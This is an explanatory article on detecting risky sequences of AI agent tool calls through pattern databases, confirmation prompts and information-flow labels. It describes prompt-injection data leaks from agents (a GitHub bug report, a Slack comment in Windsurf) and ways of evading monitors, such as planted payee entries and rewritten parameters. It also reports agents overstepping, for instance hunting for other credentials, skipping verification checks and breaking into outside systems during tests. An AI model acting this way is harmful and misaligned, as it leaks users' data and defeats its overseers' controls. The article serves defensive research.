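# Confirmation Prompts for Risky Sequences of AI Agent Tool Calls: Pattern Matching and Alert Fatigue

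## How can a series of permitted tool calls do harm?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read files, search a mailbox, run commands or send messages. Because these actions have effects outside the conversation, the programs that run agents often ask the user to approve an action before the agent takes it. These permission prompts usually cover one action at a time, but some harm comes only from a combination of actions. For example, an agent that is allowed to read files and send email can read a file of passwords and then email it to a stranger.

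One safeguard against this is a database of risky patterns, each describing a dangerous combination of earlier actions and a pending one. When the pending action completes a pattern, the program can refuse it or ask the user first. How well this works depends on the patterns and on users' attention, which declines as they approve more prompts. This is known as approval fatigue.

### Hosts, tool calls and traces

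The model acts on files and mail servers only through the host, the program that runs the agent. The model produces a tool call, a request that names a tool and gives its arguments. The host passes the call to the tool and adds the result to the text that the model reads before its next step. A session can include dozens of these rounds, and the trace is the ordered record of its messages, calls and results.

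Many hosts reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside services. Each server offers the tools of one service, such as GitHub or Slack, and the host opens a separate connection to each server. The example call in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) contains the tool's name, "get_weather", and one argument, the location New York. The call does not include why the model made it or what the model had read beforehand.

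The servers cannot fill that gap. Under the design principles in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers, and the full history stays with the host. The July 2026 revision of the protocol also has no protocol-level session linking one call to the next. A mail server therefore cannot detect that the text it is about to send came from a password file read two calls earlier. The host has a record of both calls. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *AGATE*, a defence that runs inside the host, call the host the natural enforcement point because every action the model originates has to pass through it. They add that a running command can start further processes or trigger remote services that the host does not see.

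The two most important kinds of call are sources, which bring sensitive or untrusted data into the session, and sinks, which send data out or change something in the world. The host can allow any pending call, ask the user about it, or refuse it.

Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a configuration error that keeps a web application from starting. The agent reads the error log, opens the settings file, and then opens a file that holds the database password and the keys for several online services. It then calls the email tool to send that file's contents to an outside address. Reading the secrets is a source and sending the email is a sink. Neither call is unusual by itself. A wrong password or missing key often causes a configuration error, so a human developer would open the same file. An agent that handles email writes to outside addresses every day.

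An agent can leak data through a tool call that doesn't look like sending a message. Zhang and colleagues describe a maintenance guide with an instruction for an agent to copy a "deployment check" value from a local file into a DNS record, an entry in the internet's public directory of names. The value is really the server's credential, and whoever controls the domain can read it there. Zhang and colleagues point out that permission to read a value does not include permission to transmit it.

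Two rates describe how well a check on such calls works. The detection rate, which many papers call recall, is the share of dangerous cases that the check catches, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases on which it fires. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested their own monitor on 120 dangerous and 120 harmless cases. It flagged 107 of the dangerous cases and five of the harmless ones, for a detection rate of 89% and a false-alarm rate of 4%. Neither rate means much without the other, since a host that asks before every call catches every dangerous case but also raises a false alarm on every harmless call. Even a 4% false-alarm rate means about eight needless interruptions in a session of 200 harmless calls.

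### Four causes

*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, by the AI company Anthropic, gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. Auto mode replaces most permission prompts in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, with an automated check. The running example could happen for any of these four reasons.

The first is overeagerness. The agent understands the goal but takes a step towards it that the user would not have approved. In one case from Anthropic's internal incident log, an agent met an authentication error and, without asking, began searching configuration files for other credentials that might work. Anthropic's later post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case closer to the running example. After an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, but the automated check denied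 the attempt. An overeager agent with a broken configuration might send the whole file to a supplier's support desk, which could well find the fault. Anthropic's engineers consider this behaviour tricky to catch because it resembles sensible problem-solving carried a step too far.

In an honest mistake, by contrast, the agent misjudges what its action will affect. For example, it may think a shared resource is a test copy, or that another person's code branch is its own. In the running example, it might mistake the live passwords for placeholders, or the outside address for a colleague's.

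Prompt injection is the third cause. Someone plants instructions in content that the agent will read, such as a web page or a file, and the agent follows them instead of the user's. A comment in the settings file might tell it to send the secrets to an address "for validation".

The last is a misaligned model, one that pursues a goal of its own. When Anthropic's engineers drew up the list, they wrote that they did not see this in practice. But in September 2026 Anthropic published an alignment assessment of incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. The company judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and recklessly continued.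 It found no attempt at concealment, so the models' behaviour was still quite different from secretly pursuing a plan.

Small errors can also build up. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists errors that compound across a multi-step workflow as one way an agent can end up acting outside its intended scope (*FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, 2026).

Whatever the cause, the pending email would leak the password, and Anthropic's answer in all four cases is to block the action. The cause matters more when the host is deciding whether to ask the user for approval, because asking protects no one if the user can't be trusted. Zhang and colleagues consider such a user, for example an employee who directs the agent to do something the employer has forbidden.

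### The lethal trifecta

The best-known account of when prompt injection leads to data theft is Simon Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). Willison considers an agent exposed when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. The model receives the user's request and any web page the agent fetches as a single sequence of text, and it cannot reliably tell which instructions came from the user. Anyone who can get text in front of the agent can therefore try to give it instructions. For example, an attacker could email an email assistant and ask it to forward the user's password-reset messages and then delete them.

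Newer models fall for these attacks far less often than those of 2025. The firm Trajectory Labs ran 72 attack scenarios for Anthropic in July 2026, ten times each. Anthropic reports that, with permission checks switched off, the attacks succeeded in 0.09% of attempts on average against its latest models, and in 19% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with full access. But the attacks were tuned to a different model, Claude Opus 4.7, and an attacker who tuned them to the actual target might do better. In *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, a running log of such leaks, Willison welcomed the results and asked for more independent confirmation. He still holds that the only reliable protection is to remove one of the three capabilities, usually the ability to send data out.

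An agent can leak private data even when every tool it calls works as designed. *GitHub MCP Exploited* (Invariant Labs, 2025) describes a demonstration in which an attacker files a bug report with hidden instructions in a user's public code repository. When the user asks the agent to look at the open reports, it reads the planted one, fetches data from the user's private repositories and puts it into a pull request (a proposed code change) on the public repository, where anyone can see it. In the test, the leaked details included a salary and a plan to move to South America. Invariant Labs argued that GitHub could not fix the problem by patching its server, because the tools themselves were not faulty.

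Invariant Labs named such a sequence a toxic agent flow. *Understanding Toxic Flows in MCP and the Hidden Risk of AI-Native Systems*, from the security vendor Snyk, describes a flow that runs from instructions an attacker controls, through sensitive data, to a point where the data can leave the system. None of the steps has to be malicious.

In the GitHub case, one server supplied all three capabilities. More often, the user combines them by adding, for example, a mail server one week and a web tool the next. In a March 2026 blog post, maintainers of the Model Context Protocol wrote that the risk depends on the whole session rather than on any single server. Nobody can rate their example tool, "search_emails", as safe or dangerous without knowing what else the agent can do, so the labels that servers attach to their own tools are not enough to determine the risk.

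Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a practical rule that an agent should have no more than two of three properties within one session. The properties are processing untrustworthy input, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change state or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, a person or another reliable check should supervise it. The third property is broader than Willison's because it includes actions such as deleting a database, even though no data leaves. The definition of a sink above is equally broad.

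However, the trifecta is both too broad and too narrow as a trigger for prompts. Its three properties describe what a session could do, and most sessions that could leak a secret never do. Meta's example of an agent with all three is an ordinary email assistant, and a host that asked about every action in such a session would interrupt the user constantly. The trifecta also misses the overeager agent that emails secrets to a support desk without having read anything untrusted. Meta acknowledges that its rule is not sufficient against an agent's own mistakes. To tell harmful sessions from ordinary ones, the host has to look at what the agent has actually done.

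### Local and cumulative violations

Hossain and colleagues distinguish two ways a call can break a user's rules. A local violation is evident from the pending call and its arguments, as when the agent tries to send money to a prohibited recipient. Recognising a cumulative violation requires knowing about earlier events, or which files the agent used to make the file it is now sending.

In one example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only summary totals to the external auditor. The agent reads a vendor's note that contains planted instructions, and it copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks to send report.csv to the auditor.

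Suppose the host checks only that last call. The agent has permission to use the sending tool, the auditor is an approved recipient whom the user named, and the file name is unremarkable. The call passes, and the auditor receives what the user had ruled out.

A stricter check of the same call would not help. Suppose that in a second session the agent ignored the vendor's note and wrote only the totals into report.csv. The pending call would be identical to the one in the first session, with the same tool, recipient and file name. A check of single calls computes a verdict *V*(*a*) from the call *a* alone, so its verdict is the same in both sessions. If it allows the call, the raw rows go out in the first session. If it asks or refuses, it also interrupts or blocks the harmless second session. Only a check of the form *V*(*h*, *a*), which also takes the session's history *h* as an input, can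 distinguish the two.

The host could open the attachment, which would help in this instance because rows look different from totals. But it would still need the user's restriction, which is in the first message of the trace and not in the call. Data can also change form before it is sent. Zhang and colleagues, whose defence compares outgoing material with what the agent read earlier, report that rewriting a parameter was enough to get past it.

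Hossain and colleagues measured how much session history helps by removing it from their monitor. The full monitor, which records which files the agent made from which others, caught 69 of 80 cumulative violations. Without its memory of the session, it caught 16. The 80 cases are five scripted variants of each of 16 templates, so they are closer to 16 independent tests than to 80, and the exact percentages deserve little weight. Still, a drop this large is hard to attribute to the choice of templates.

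The violation in the running example may or may not be local. If the user's employer forbids all email to outside addresses, the violation is local and a simple rule catches it, but few offices could work under that rule. Where outside email is normal, a scanner might recognise a password in the message body, but not if the agent has first compressed or summarised the file. Then the only clue is that the agent opened the secrets a few calls earlier.

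Rules about destinations fail in a similar way. Willison's log for 2026 has two cases in which an attacker could get data even though the agent sent it to a destination the rules allowed. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork let an agent email the user's own inbox without approval, but the messages could include images hosted elsewhere. When the user opened such a message, the request for the image could carry data to an attacker's server. Anthropic's Claude Cowork limited outgoing traffic to a list of approved domains, which included Anthropic's own. Researchers planted instructions that included an attacker's access key for Anthropic's service, and the agent uploaded the user's files to the attacker's account.

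### A leak without a prompt

Windsurf is a code editor with a built-in agent. In Embrace The Red's *Windsurf MCP Integration*, a security researcher describes testing a default installation in 2025 with an MCP server for the workplace chat service Slack, taken from Windsurf's own store. The researcher put a comment in a source file that told any agent explaining the file to fetch the latest message from a channel named "private-team-discussions" and post it to another channel, which was public. The agent did both without asking the user for approval. Windsurf ran MCP tools automatically, and at the time users could switch off individual tools but could not make the agent wait for approval before calling them. The researcher reported the problem on 30 May 2025. After publication began, Windsurf's chief executive told the researcher that fixes were under way.

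This was a staged demonstration, but it took only one comment and two calls to Slack. The calls read and posted messages, which is what people install a Slack tool to do.

The obvious remedy is to ask the user for approval. MCP's specification recommends that applications show confirmation prompts and that a person always be able to deny a tool call. The Windsurf researcher also favours approval for the most consequential actions, as the best mitigation the industry has, but concedes that people who see many such prompts learn to click through them. Claude Desktop, the application used in the GitHub demonstration, asks by default before individual calls, but Invariant Labs says many users already choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. In Claude Code, users approve 97% of prompts.

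Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial products in May and June 2026 and found that they tended towards two extremes. Some prompted users frequently. ChatGPT's chat mode, for example, required approval for every action that fell under a permission policy, and users could not grant it in advance. Others left the decision to automated reviewers that gave users little insight or control.

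Even a user who read every prompt carefully would often miss the harm, because each prompt describes only one call. A prompt for the second Slack call could show the channel and the text of the message, but not that the text came from a private channel a moment earlier. A prompt for the invoice file would show an approved auditor and a harmless-looking file name. If the host asks about every call, users tire and pay less attention to the prompts, but if it asks only about calls that look dangerous by themselves, it lets the sequence through.

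## What goes into a database of risky patterns?

Researchers checked for risky combinations on phones long before AI agents existed. *On lightweight mobile phone application certification* (Enck, Ongtang and McDaniel, 2009) describes Kirin, a program that compared the permissions an Android app requested with nine rules before the phone installed it. Most of the rules named a combination of permissions. An app failed if it could detect phone calls, record audio and use the internet, because it could record calls and send them away. It also failed if it could read the phone's location, use the internet and start automatically when the phone booted, because it could secretly track the user.

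Enck and colleagues tested Kirin's rules on 311 of the most popular apps in the Android Market. The rules flagged five apps with dangerous functions and another five that requested a risky combination of permissions but had a reasonable use for it. Most apps raised no alarm, but about half of the alarms were false. These false alarms were hard to avoid because a list of permissions shows only what an app might do. An entry in a pattern database can also use the order and arguments of an agent's actual calls.

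### The fields of an entry

An entry consists mainly of a source class and a sink class. A class groups calls with the same kind of effect, so one entry can cover a password file whether the agent opens it with a file tool, a shell command or a cloud storage server. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) describes a rule-based system that vets tools before an agent may use them and then checks the agent's calls. In the paper's case study, an agent queries a database and then updates a project page on GitHub. Both tools are harmless and the task permits both calls, but ToolGuardian blocks the sequence because one of its rules forbids any external project update after a sensitive read unless the workflow's policy explicitly allows the transfer.

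The same two classes often occur together in ordinary work, so most entries also need conditions on the tool calls' arguments. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) compares two sessions of a banking agent. In both, the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. The money goes to a supplier whose account number is in the transaction history in the harmless session, and to an account that appears only in the text of an email in the attacked one. An entry that matches only payees missing from the transaction history can flag the attacked session without flagging the harmless one.

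"Unknown" needs a careful definition, though. Kekatos and colleagues planted a line that looked like a directory entry for the attacker's account. In the banking tests, this defeated the simple version of the check in 94% of the cases the check had previously caught. The attack stopped working once they counted a payee as known only if the account number came from a lookup the agent itself had made.

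The window sets how far back the host looks for the source. For secrets, it should normally cover the whole session, since the model can still use what it read an hour ago. A limit in hours suits events that lose relevance over time. Kekatos and colleagues wrote example rules under which a user's consent to export data lapses after 24 hours, and a third command to the same device within six hours raises an alarm. A short window reduces false alarms, but an agent following planted instructions may send the data after the window has closed.

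Exceptions cover harmless cases that would otherwise match. The entry also needs a verdict and, if the verdict is to ask the user, the text to show them. The remaining fields are for the people who maintain the database. Test traces are sessions that the pattern must or must not match. The owner decides on changes, and the version number links an old log to the rule in force at the time.

The entry below is an illustration for the running example of the emailed secrets file. It does not come from any product.

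| Field | Illustrative content |
|---|---|
| Name and version | Secret, then outside message; version 4 |
| Source class | Calls that return passwords or access keys |
| Sink class | Calls that send an email, a chat message, an upload or a web request |
| Conditions on arguments | At least one recipient is outside the company's own domains |
| Window | The whole session |
| Exceptions | The file is a template with placeholder values, or the user's own message named both the file and the recipient |
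| Verdict | Ask the user; refuse if no user is present |
| Text for the user | "This email goes outside your company. Earlier in this session, the agent read a file with your database password and service keys." |
| Test trace: must fire | The agent reads the error log, the settings file and the secrets file, then emails the secrets to an outside address |
| Test trace: must stay silent | The agent reads the same three files, corrects the settings and emails a colleague that the application works again |
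| Owner | The company's security team |

This entry will still raise some false alarms. Suppose the agent reads the secrets file, corrects a mistyped key and emails an outside client that the website is back up. The email contains no secret, but the entry matches. Requiring the message to contain text from the file would prevent this false alarm, but would miss an agent that compresses or rewrites the secrets first. To reduce both kinds of error, the host needs lineage, a record of which data the agent used to produce each output.

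### Sorting tools into classes

An entry about outside messages applies to a messaging tool only if someone has put the tool into that class. Sorting tools by keywords in their names takes the least work. Kekatos and colleagues used five classes: destructive actions, switching off protections, payments, exports of data, and changes to devices or settings. For example, a tool with "delete" or "purge" in its name goes into the destructive class, and one with "upload" or "send_email" counts as an export.

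To test this, they labelled 54 tool names by hand and compared the labels with the keyword results. The two matched exactly for 47 names, or 87%. That figure slightly overstates the keywords' accuracy, because 20 of the 54 tools only look things up, and a separate rule leaves names that begin with "get_", "list_" and similar prefixes unclassified. If that rule handled all 20 correctly, the keywords correctly sorted 27 of the other 34, or 79%. The keywords found all seven destructive tools but only four of the six that export data, and exports are the sinks that matter most for theft.

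A wrong match can also switch a pattern off without anyone noticing. The researchers' list of words for user approval originally included "ack", short for "acknowledge", which also appears in "invite_user_to_slack" and "remove_user_from_slack". Agents called these two tools 595 times in the recorded sessions. The checker treated each call as user approval and suppressed every later alarm in the session. After the researchers corrected the word, the rules caught 64% of successful attacks in the Slack tests, up from 40%.

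These five classes are all kinds of sink. Lookup tools have no class, although many patterns start with reading a secret or a private channel. The tool's name doesn't help much in identifying these reads, because whether a call to "read_file" is sensitive depends on the file. The host has to check the path or the returned contents.

### Hints from the server

The server that provides a tool could describe it. MCP lets a server attach four yes-or-no hints to each tool:

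| Hint | Meaning when true | Default |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool does not modify its environment | False |
| destructiveHint | Its changes may destroy things as well as add them | True |
| idempotentHint | Repeating the call with the same arguments is safe | False |
| openWorldHint | The tool deals with outside parties or content | True |

If a server provides no hints about a tool, the host should assume that the tool can change things, destroy things and reach the outside world.

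A server can mark a tool as read-only and still delete the user's files. The specification therefore requires hosts to treat hints as untrusted unless the server is trusted. According to the Model Context Protocol's March 2026 blog post, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked during the original review how a client could use a flag it can't trust. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, argued that clients should ignore hints from untrusted servers. The final text lets each client decide how much weight to give a hint, and most clients trust a server once it is installed.

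A host can still use some untrusted hints safely. If an unknown server marks its tool as destructive, the host can act on that hint because a false one would lead to at most an unnecessary prompt. Trusting a "read-only" hint is riskier because the user could lose files if it is false.

Even accurate hints leave out much of the information a pattern needs. None of the four indicates whether a tool returns private data. The most relevant, openWorldHint, can signal that a tool may bring in untrusted content, but it doesn't distinguish fetching a page from sending a message.

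Developers at GitHub and OpenAI have proposed filling this gap with annotations for trust and sensitivity. According to Morrow's summary in *SEP-1862* (2025), these could mark a tool's results as sensitive or private, flag suspected malicious activity, and record where the data came from. The sensitivity marks would persist through the session. *SEP-1862* itself is a companion proposal that would let the host query a server for the hints that apply to a particular call. This would help with a tool that can either read or delete files, because its fixed hints have to cover the worst case.

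Neither proposal had become part of the Model Context Protocol by late 2026. The protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, from April 2026, lists both as drafts, and the group it established can recommend changes but cannot adopt them. Neither is in the protocol's index of accepted and final proposals, whose newest entry dates from 5 October. The protocol's guidelines require an accepted proposal to have a sponsor, a working prototype and the votes of more than half of the core maintainers. The next release of the specification is due on 30 March 2027, and under the schedule announced in November, proposals for it have to be final by mid-January.

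An organisation that runs both the host and the servers doesn't have to wait, because MCP already allows custom labels in a tool's metadata. But off-the-shelf clients will ignore labels they don't recognise.

### Observing what tools do

A host can also run a tool and record what it does. Ravindran and Deochake tested this on eight harmless tools and eight malicious versions of open-source tools. The malicious versions kept the original descriptions and functions but added hidden behaviour. For example, one database tool also sent the records it retrieved to a remote address.

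Ravindran and Deochake gave ToolGuardian evidence about each tool in stages. With only the tools' descriptions, its rules rejected five of the eight malicious tools and five of the eight harmless ones, an accuracy of 50%. Adding system calls, the requests a running program makes to the operating system, raised accuracy to 81%. The researchers then added a trial run against imitation services, which showed what data each tool read and where it sent requests. Accuracy rose to 88%, with six malicious tools rejected and no harmless ones.

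Reading the source code as well lowered accuracy back to 81%. The rules now caught seven malicious tools but rejected two harmless ones, including a terminal controller that can run programs and capture the screen, functions an administrator may want. With 16 tools, each mistake changes accuracy by six percentage points, so the ranking of the better methods is uncertain. It is much clearer that descriptions are weak evidence, because the malicious tools had the same descriptions as the originals.

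The trial runs are useful for a pattern database even when no tool is malicious, because they produce facts such as "reads database records" or "changes remote state" that translate directly into source and sink classes. But a trial run exercises only some of a tool's code, and an update can change the rest, so the host should repeat the run after each update. Some tools have no single class. A shell can read a secret, send a message or delete a folder, so the host has to classify each command.

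### A catalogue of patterns

Claude Code's auto mode offers a point of comparison for the contents of a database. It comes with more than twenty block rules, which Anthropic sorts into four groups:

- "Destroy or exfiltrate" covers irreversible loss and sending internal data out.
- "Degrade security posture" covers actions that make a system harder to monitor or defend, such as disabling logs.
- "Cross trust boundaries" includes running code from outside sources and scanning stores of credentials for ones that work.
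- "Bypass review or affect others" includes skipping safeguards on shared systems and changing jobs that the agent did not create.

The next table lists eight patterns. Some are adapted from Anthropic's incident examples, the banking sessions and the attacks in the previous section, and the others were made up to fill gaps. Each has a harmless twin, a similar session that the host should not interrupt. The last column gives the closest group in auto mode.

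| Risky sequence | Harmless twin | Auto mode group |
|---|---|---|
| Reads a secret, then sends a message outside | Reads the same secret, then messages a colleague about the repair | Destroy or exfiltrate |
| Reads a private record, then posts in public | Reads a private record, then comments in the same private project | Destroy or exfiltrate |
| Downloads a program, then runs it | Installs a package that the project already lists | Cross trust boundaries |
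| Fails to log in, then searches for other credentials | Fails to log in, then renews its own login in the standard way | Cross trust boundaries |
| Reads an email, then pays an account named only there | Reads an invoice, then pays a supplier from the account history | None |
| Fails a safety check, then repeats the command with the check switched off | Fails a safety check, fixes the fault, then repeats the command | Bypass review or affect others |
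| Searches for a job by name, then cancels the closest match | Cancels a job that it started in the same session | Bypass review or affect others |
| Reads a web page, then disables a server's security log | Disables debug messages on a test copy at the user's request | Degrade security posture |

Auto mode has no counterpart to the payment pattern because it is for a coding agent. A bank would need several entries about payments and perhaps none about code. Some of auto mode's rules don't depend on a sequence of calls. For example, force-overwriting a shared code history is dangerous whatever the agent did beforehand, so a host needs rules for single calls as well as patterns.

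Auto mode's default exceptions resemble the harmless twins. They let the agent install packages that the project declares, log in through standard procedures and push code to the session's own working branch. Auto mode also has a separate setting for the trust boundary, which lists the domains, storage and services that count as internal. By default, it includes only the code repository that the user is working in. A pattern database would also benefit from a separate list, because half of the entries above depend on what counts as outside. A company that acquires a new domain would then have to update only that list.

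### Where patterns come from

Incident logs are the most direct source. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent listed the branches on the remote server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern. The user may have meant only the local branches. In another, a deployment failed a check and the agent retried it with an option that skipped verification. Incidents like these show that the problem occurs in practice, and each provides a realistic sequence and a first test trace. But logs contain only failures that have already happened and that somebody noticed.

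Threat catalogues start from what could go wrong. Ravindran and Deochake list harms to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data and systems, as well as unsafe combinations of tools. Their seven templates for multi-step workflows include reading local project files and then changing something remote, and destroying something locally and then spreading the change elsewhere. One template is a read-only workflow with no outside contact, which provides a case the rules should not flag. Enck and colleagues similarly derived Kirin's rules from an analysis of what needed protection on an Android phone.

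Recorded traces are a third source, which the host's developers can replay without running an agent. Kekatos and colleagues replayed thousands of sessions from public collections, including AgentDojo, a test suite for prompt injection. These collections lack some of the information that entries rely on. None of the three main ones has real timestamps, so developers cannot use them to test a time window measured in hours. AgentDojo's 6,899 sessions also contain no approvals, because the simulated user writes only one message, at the start. Kekatos and colleagues therefore propose recording twelve fields for every event, including the time, the recipient, the source of the data, and identifiers for the session and any approval. A host that keeps its own traces can record these fields from the beginning.

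### Testing, narrowing and retiring entries

At a minimum, an entry should match the harmful trace and not its harmless twin. Small changes to the traces make the test harder. Kekatos and colleagues moved events across the edge of a window, changed identifiers, inserted irrelevant events and duplicated others, and their monitoring program gave the expected verdict in all 780 tests. They had written both the rules and the test sessions, so the result confirms that the program applies the rules correctly, but not that the rules catch real attacks.

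ToolGuardian's tests have the same weakness. It classified all 20 of its scenarios correctly, but Ravindran and Deochake had designed the scenarios alongside the rules. They recommend scenarios by independent authors and mutation tests, in which a developer deliberately damages a rule to see whether any test fails. In an experiment similar to a mutation test, they removed the rules about combinations from a version of ToolGuardian written in ordinary program code. It still passed all 12 tests of single calls but wrongly allowed four harmful workflows.

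Once an entry is in use, its owner will mostly need to narrow it. For example, narrowing the banking rule from all payments to those with unknown payees cut false alarms from 11 to 6 in 25 harmless sessions, but it also reduced the share of successful attacks caught from 79% to 70%. Attackers can also try to imitate any exception, as with the planted directory entry, so for each exception the owner should add a test for the harmful case that most resembles it.

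Changes like these are the reason for the version number. After Kekatos and colleagues corrected the keyword errors, their rules caught 70% of the successful AgentDojo attacks in the same recorded sessions, up from 62%. Someone comparing the two figures without knowing the versions might conclude that the attacks had become easier to catch.

An owner can retire an entry when the tools it covers are gone or a stronger control makes it unnecessary. For example, a prompt about outside web requests adds nothing if the network blocks all outgoing traffic from the agent. Rare alarms are a poor reason to retire an entry, because a pattern for a rare attack should rarely fire. Rerunning the entry on its test traces is a better response, since a renamed tool may have stopped it from matching.

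### What a list cannot cover

A list of known patterns misses combinations nobody thought to include. Kekatos and colleagues tested their five classes on STAC, a collection of 483 attack chains in which apparently harmless calls lead to a harmful last step. In 136 of the chains, the last step fell outside all five classes. For example, the agent edited spam rules, changed a calendar or added text to an existing document. New classes would cover some of these cases, but a class for every document edit would also match a lot of ordinary work.

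In about 29% of the STAC cases, the harm depended on the meaning of text, such as the content of a message. When an agent sends someone dangerous advice, the tool, the recipient and the order of the calls can all be normal, so a pattern that matches the sent message can't detect that the advice is dangerous.

Long tasks are difficult too. ToolGuardian's test workflows are short, and Ravindran and Deochake acknowledge that real agents may pass data through many intermediate files and transformations before any harm occurs. A shared database also can't contain a restriction that a user invents for one task, such as sending an auditor only the totals. The host would have to create a temporary entry from the user's message.

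A host can instead list what the agent may do, and ask for confirmation or refuse when the agent tries anything else. This covers attacks that nobody foresaw, but it also interrupts harmless work missing from the list.

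## How does a host match recent calls against the patterns?

Whether the database lists forbidden combinations or permitted ones, the host has to compare each pending call with the session's history before the call runs. In outline, the loop looks like this:

```
before the agent's pending call c runs:
    c = normalise(c)              # full paths, domains, tool classes
    s = state of this session     # earlier calls, labels, lineage
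    verdict = allow
    for each pattern p in the database:
        if p matches (s, c) and no exception applies:
            verdict = the stricter of verdict and p.verdict
    if verdict is "ask":
        verdict = the user's answer about exactly this call
    if verdict is "allow":
        result = run(c)
        update s with c and result
    otherwise:
        tell the agent that the host denied the call
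    log c, the matching patterns and the verdict
```

The host normalises each call so that different spellings of the same thing take one form. It turns a relative file path into a full one, extracts the domain from an email address and looks up the tool's class. It updates the state only after the call returns, because the returned text can show that the call was a source. When an agent requests several calls at once, the host has to process them in order, since one call may write the file that the next one sends.

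The main difference between matching methods is what they keep as the session's state.

### A window over recent calls

A host can match patterns using only a list of the last *n* calls. If the agent read the secrets file at call *i* and the pending email is call *t*, the pattern matches only when *t* − *i* ≤ *n*. In the running example, the agent sends the email right after opening the file, so even *n* = 1 catches it. But if the agent tries a repair, restarts the application and runs a dozen tests between reading the file and emailing the outside address, a list with *n* = 10 no longer includes the file read, although the password is still in the text the model reads.

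No fixed window size *n* suits all tasks. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, tested agents on two collections of tasks. Most AgentDojo tasks take no more than five turns, while those in Toolathlon, which gives agents 32 applications such as GitHub and Notion, take dozens. A window tuned on the short tasks would be too small to keep the early calls of the long ones.

To match a two-step pattern across a whole session, the host needs to store only one flag for each source class, such as "this session has read a secret", rather than every call. If the flag never expires, the host can't miss an email sent long after the read. However, once the agent has opened the secrets file, every later message to an outside address matches the pattern.

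### Ordered pairs of calls

With a rule language, the owner of a pattern can state the order of events and the conditions on them directly. In Invariant Labs' *Dataflow Rules*, the operator "->" between two events means that the second comes at any point after the first. The operator "~>" means that it comes immediately after, which amounts to a window of one. A rule for the running example could look like this:

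```
raise "Secret, then outside email" if:
    (out: ToolOutput) -> (call: ToolCall)
    any(secrets(out.content))
    call is tool:send_email({ to: "^(?!.*@example\.com$).*$" })
```

The rule fires when a tool returns text containing a secret and the agent later emails an address outside example.com, no matter how many tests it runs in between. But the rule relies on a detector called "secrets", and Invariant Labs' *Advanced Guardrails* lists only four types of key that it detects: GitHub, Amazon's cloud, Microsoft's cloud storage and Slack. If the file held only a database password, the rule would not fire, so it also needs a condition on the file's path.

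Conditions on addresses are easy to get wrong. Invariant Labs' announcement of the language includes an example rule meant to fire when the agent reads the inbox and then emails someone outside the company. The rule's address pattern puts the company's domain in square brackets, which denote a set of single characters, so it checks only whether the first character after the @ sign occurs in "ourcompany.com". The rule fires for gmail.com but not for outlook.com or yahoo.com, because "o" and "y" are in the set. Another rule in the same announcement handles the domain correctly. An example rule in *Advanced Guardrails* doesn't check where the address ends, so it would accept anna@company.com.example.net as a company address. A host that extracts the whole domain before comparing it avoids both errors.

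Invariant Labs calls "->" the flow operator, but it tests only the order of events, not whether data passed between them. An assistant that reads the inbox and then answers a customer would trigger the inbox rule every time. A second version of the rule fires only if a detector finds a prompt injection in the inbox, but according to the documentation, this kind of detector is only a heuristic. Rules can also count events and, for example, raise an alarm when an agent starts a third virtual machine.

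Other rules require an earlier call instead of forbidding one. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, whose rule language includes Before, After and Seq (sequence). In one example, a shop's customer service agent must identify the customer before it opens an order. The Before rule requires an earlier successful lookup that returned the order's owner. The trace may not show who owns the order, so Agent-C can query the shop's records to find out. An After rule requires a later call, such as closing a file that the agent opened, so the host can't tell that the agent has broken the rule until the session is about to end.

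Agent-C translates the rules and the trace into a logical formula, and a solver checks each proposed call against it before the call runs. If a call breaks a rule, an open-weight model can resume from the last acceptable part of the call, but a model behind a commercial service has to write the whole call again. On retail and airline tasks, compliance with the rules rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. Both models also completed somewhat more tasks. Compliance reached 100% because Agent-C never runs a call that breaks a rule, so the figure isn't evidence that the rules cover every danger.

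In the running example, an Agent-C rule could compare the email's text with the output of the earlier read, but it would miss secrets that the agent had compressed or reworded. The temporal-logic rules of Kekatos and colleagues, which also describe the order and arguments of calls, have the same weakness.

### Labels that stay with the data

The host can judge whether a message could contain a secret in any form by labeling data and carrying the labels over to whatever the agent makes from it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft system that gives messages, arguments and results two labels. One specifies who may read the data, and the other specifies whether the data is trusted or could contain an attacker's text.

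When several inputs go into one result, the join rule gives the result the strictest combination of their labels. Writing ⊔ for the join, the label of a tool's result is

label(result) = label(call) ⊔ label(arguments) ⊔ label(data the tool read).

The join of two reader lists is their intersection. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a summary of both. A result is untrusted if any of its inputs is untrusted. The host cannot determine which parts of a conversation the model used, so the model's response gets the joined labels of everything in the conversation.

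FIDES can then check two policies before each call:

- The agent may take a consequential action, such as sending money, only if the call and its arguments are trusted.
- The agent may send data only if every recipient is among its permitted readers.

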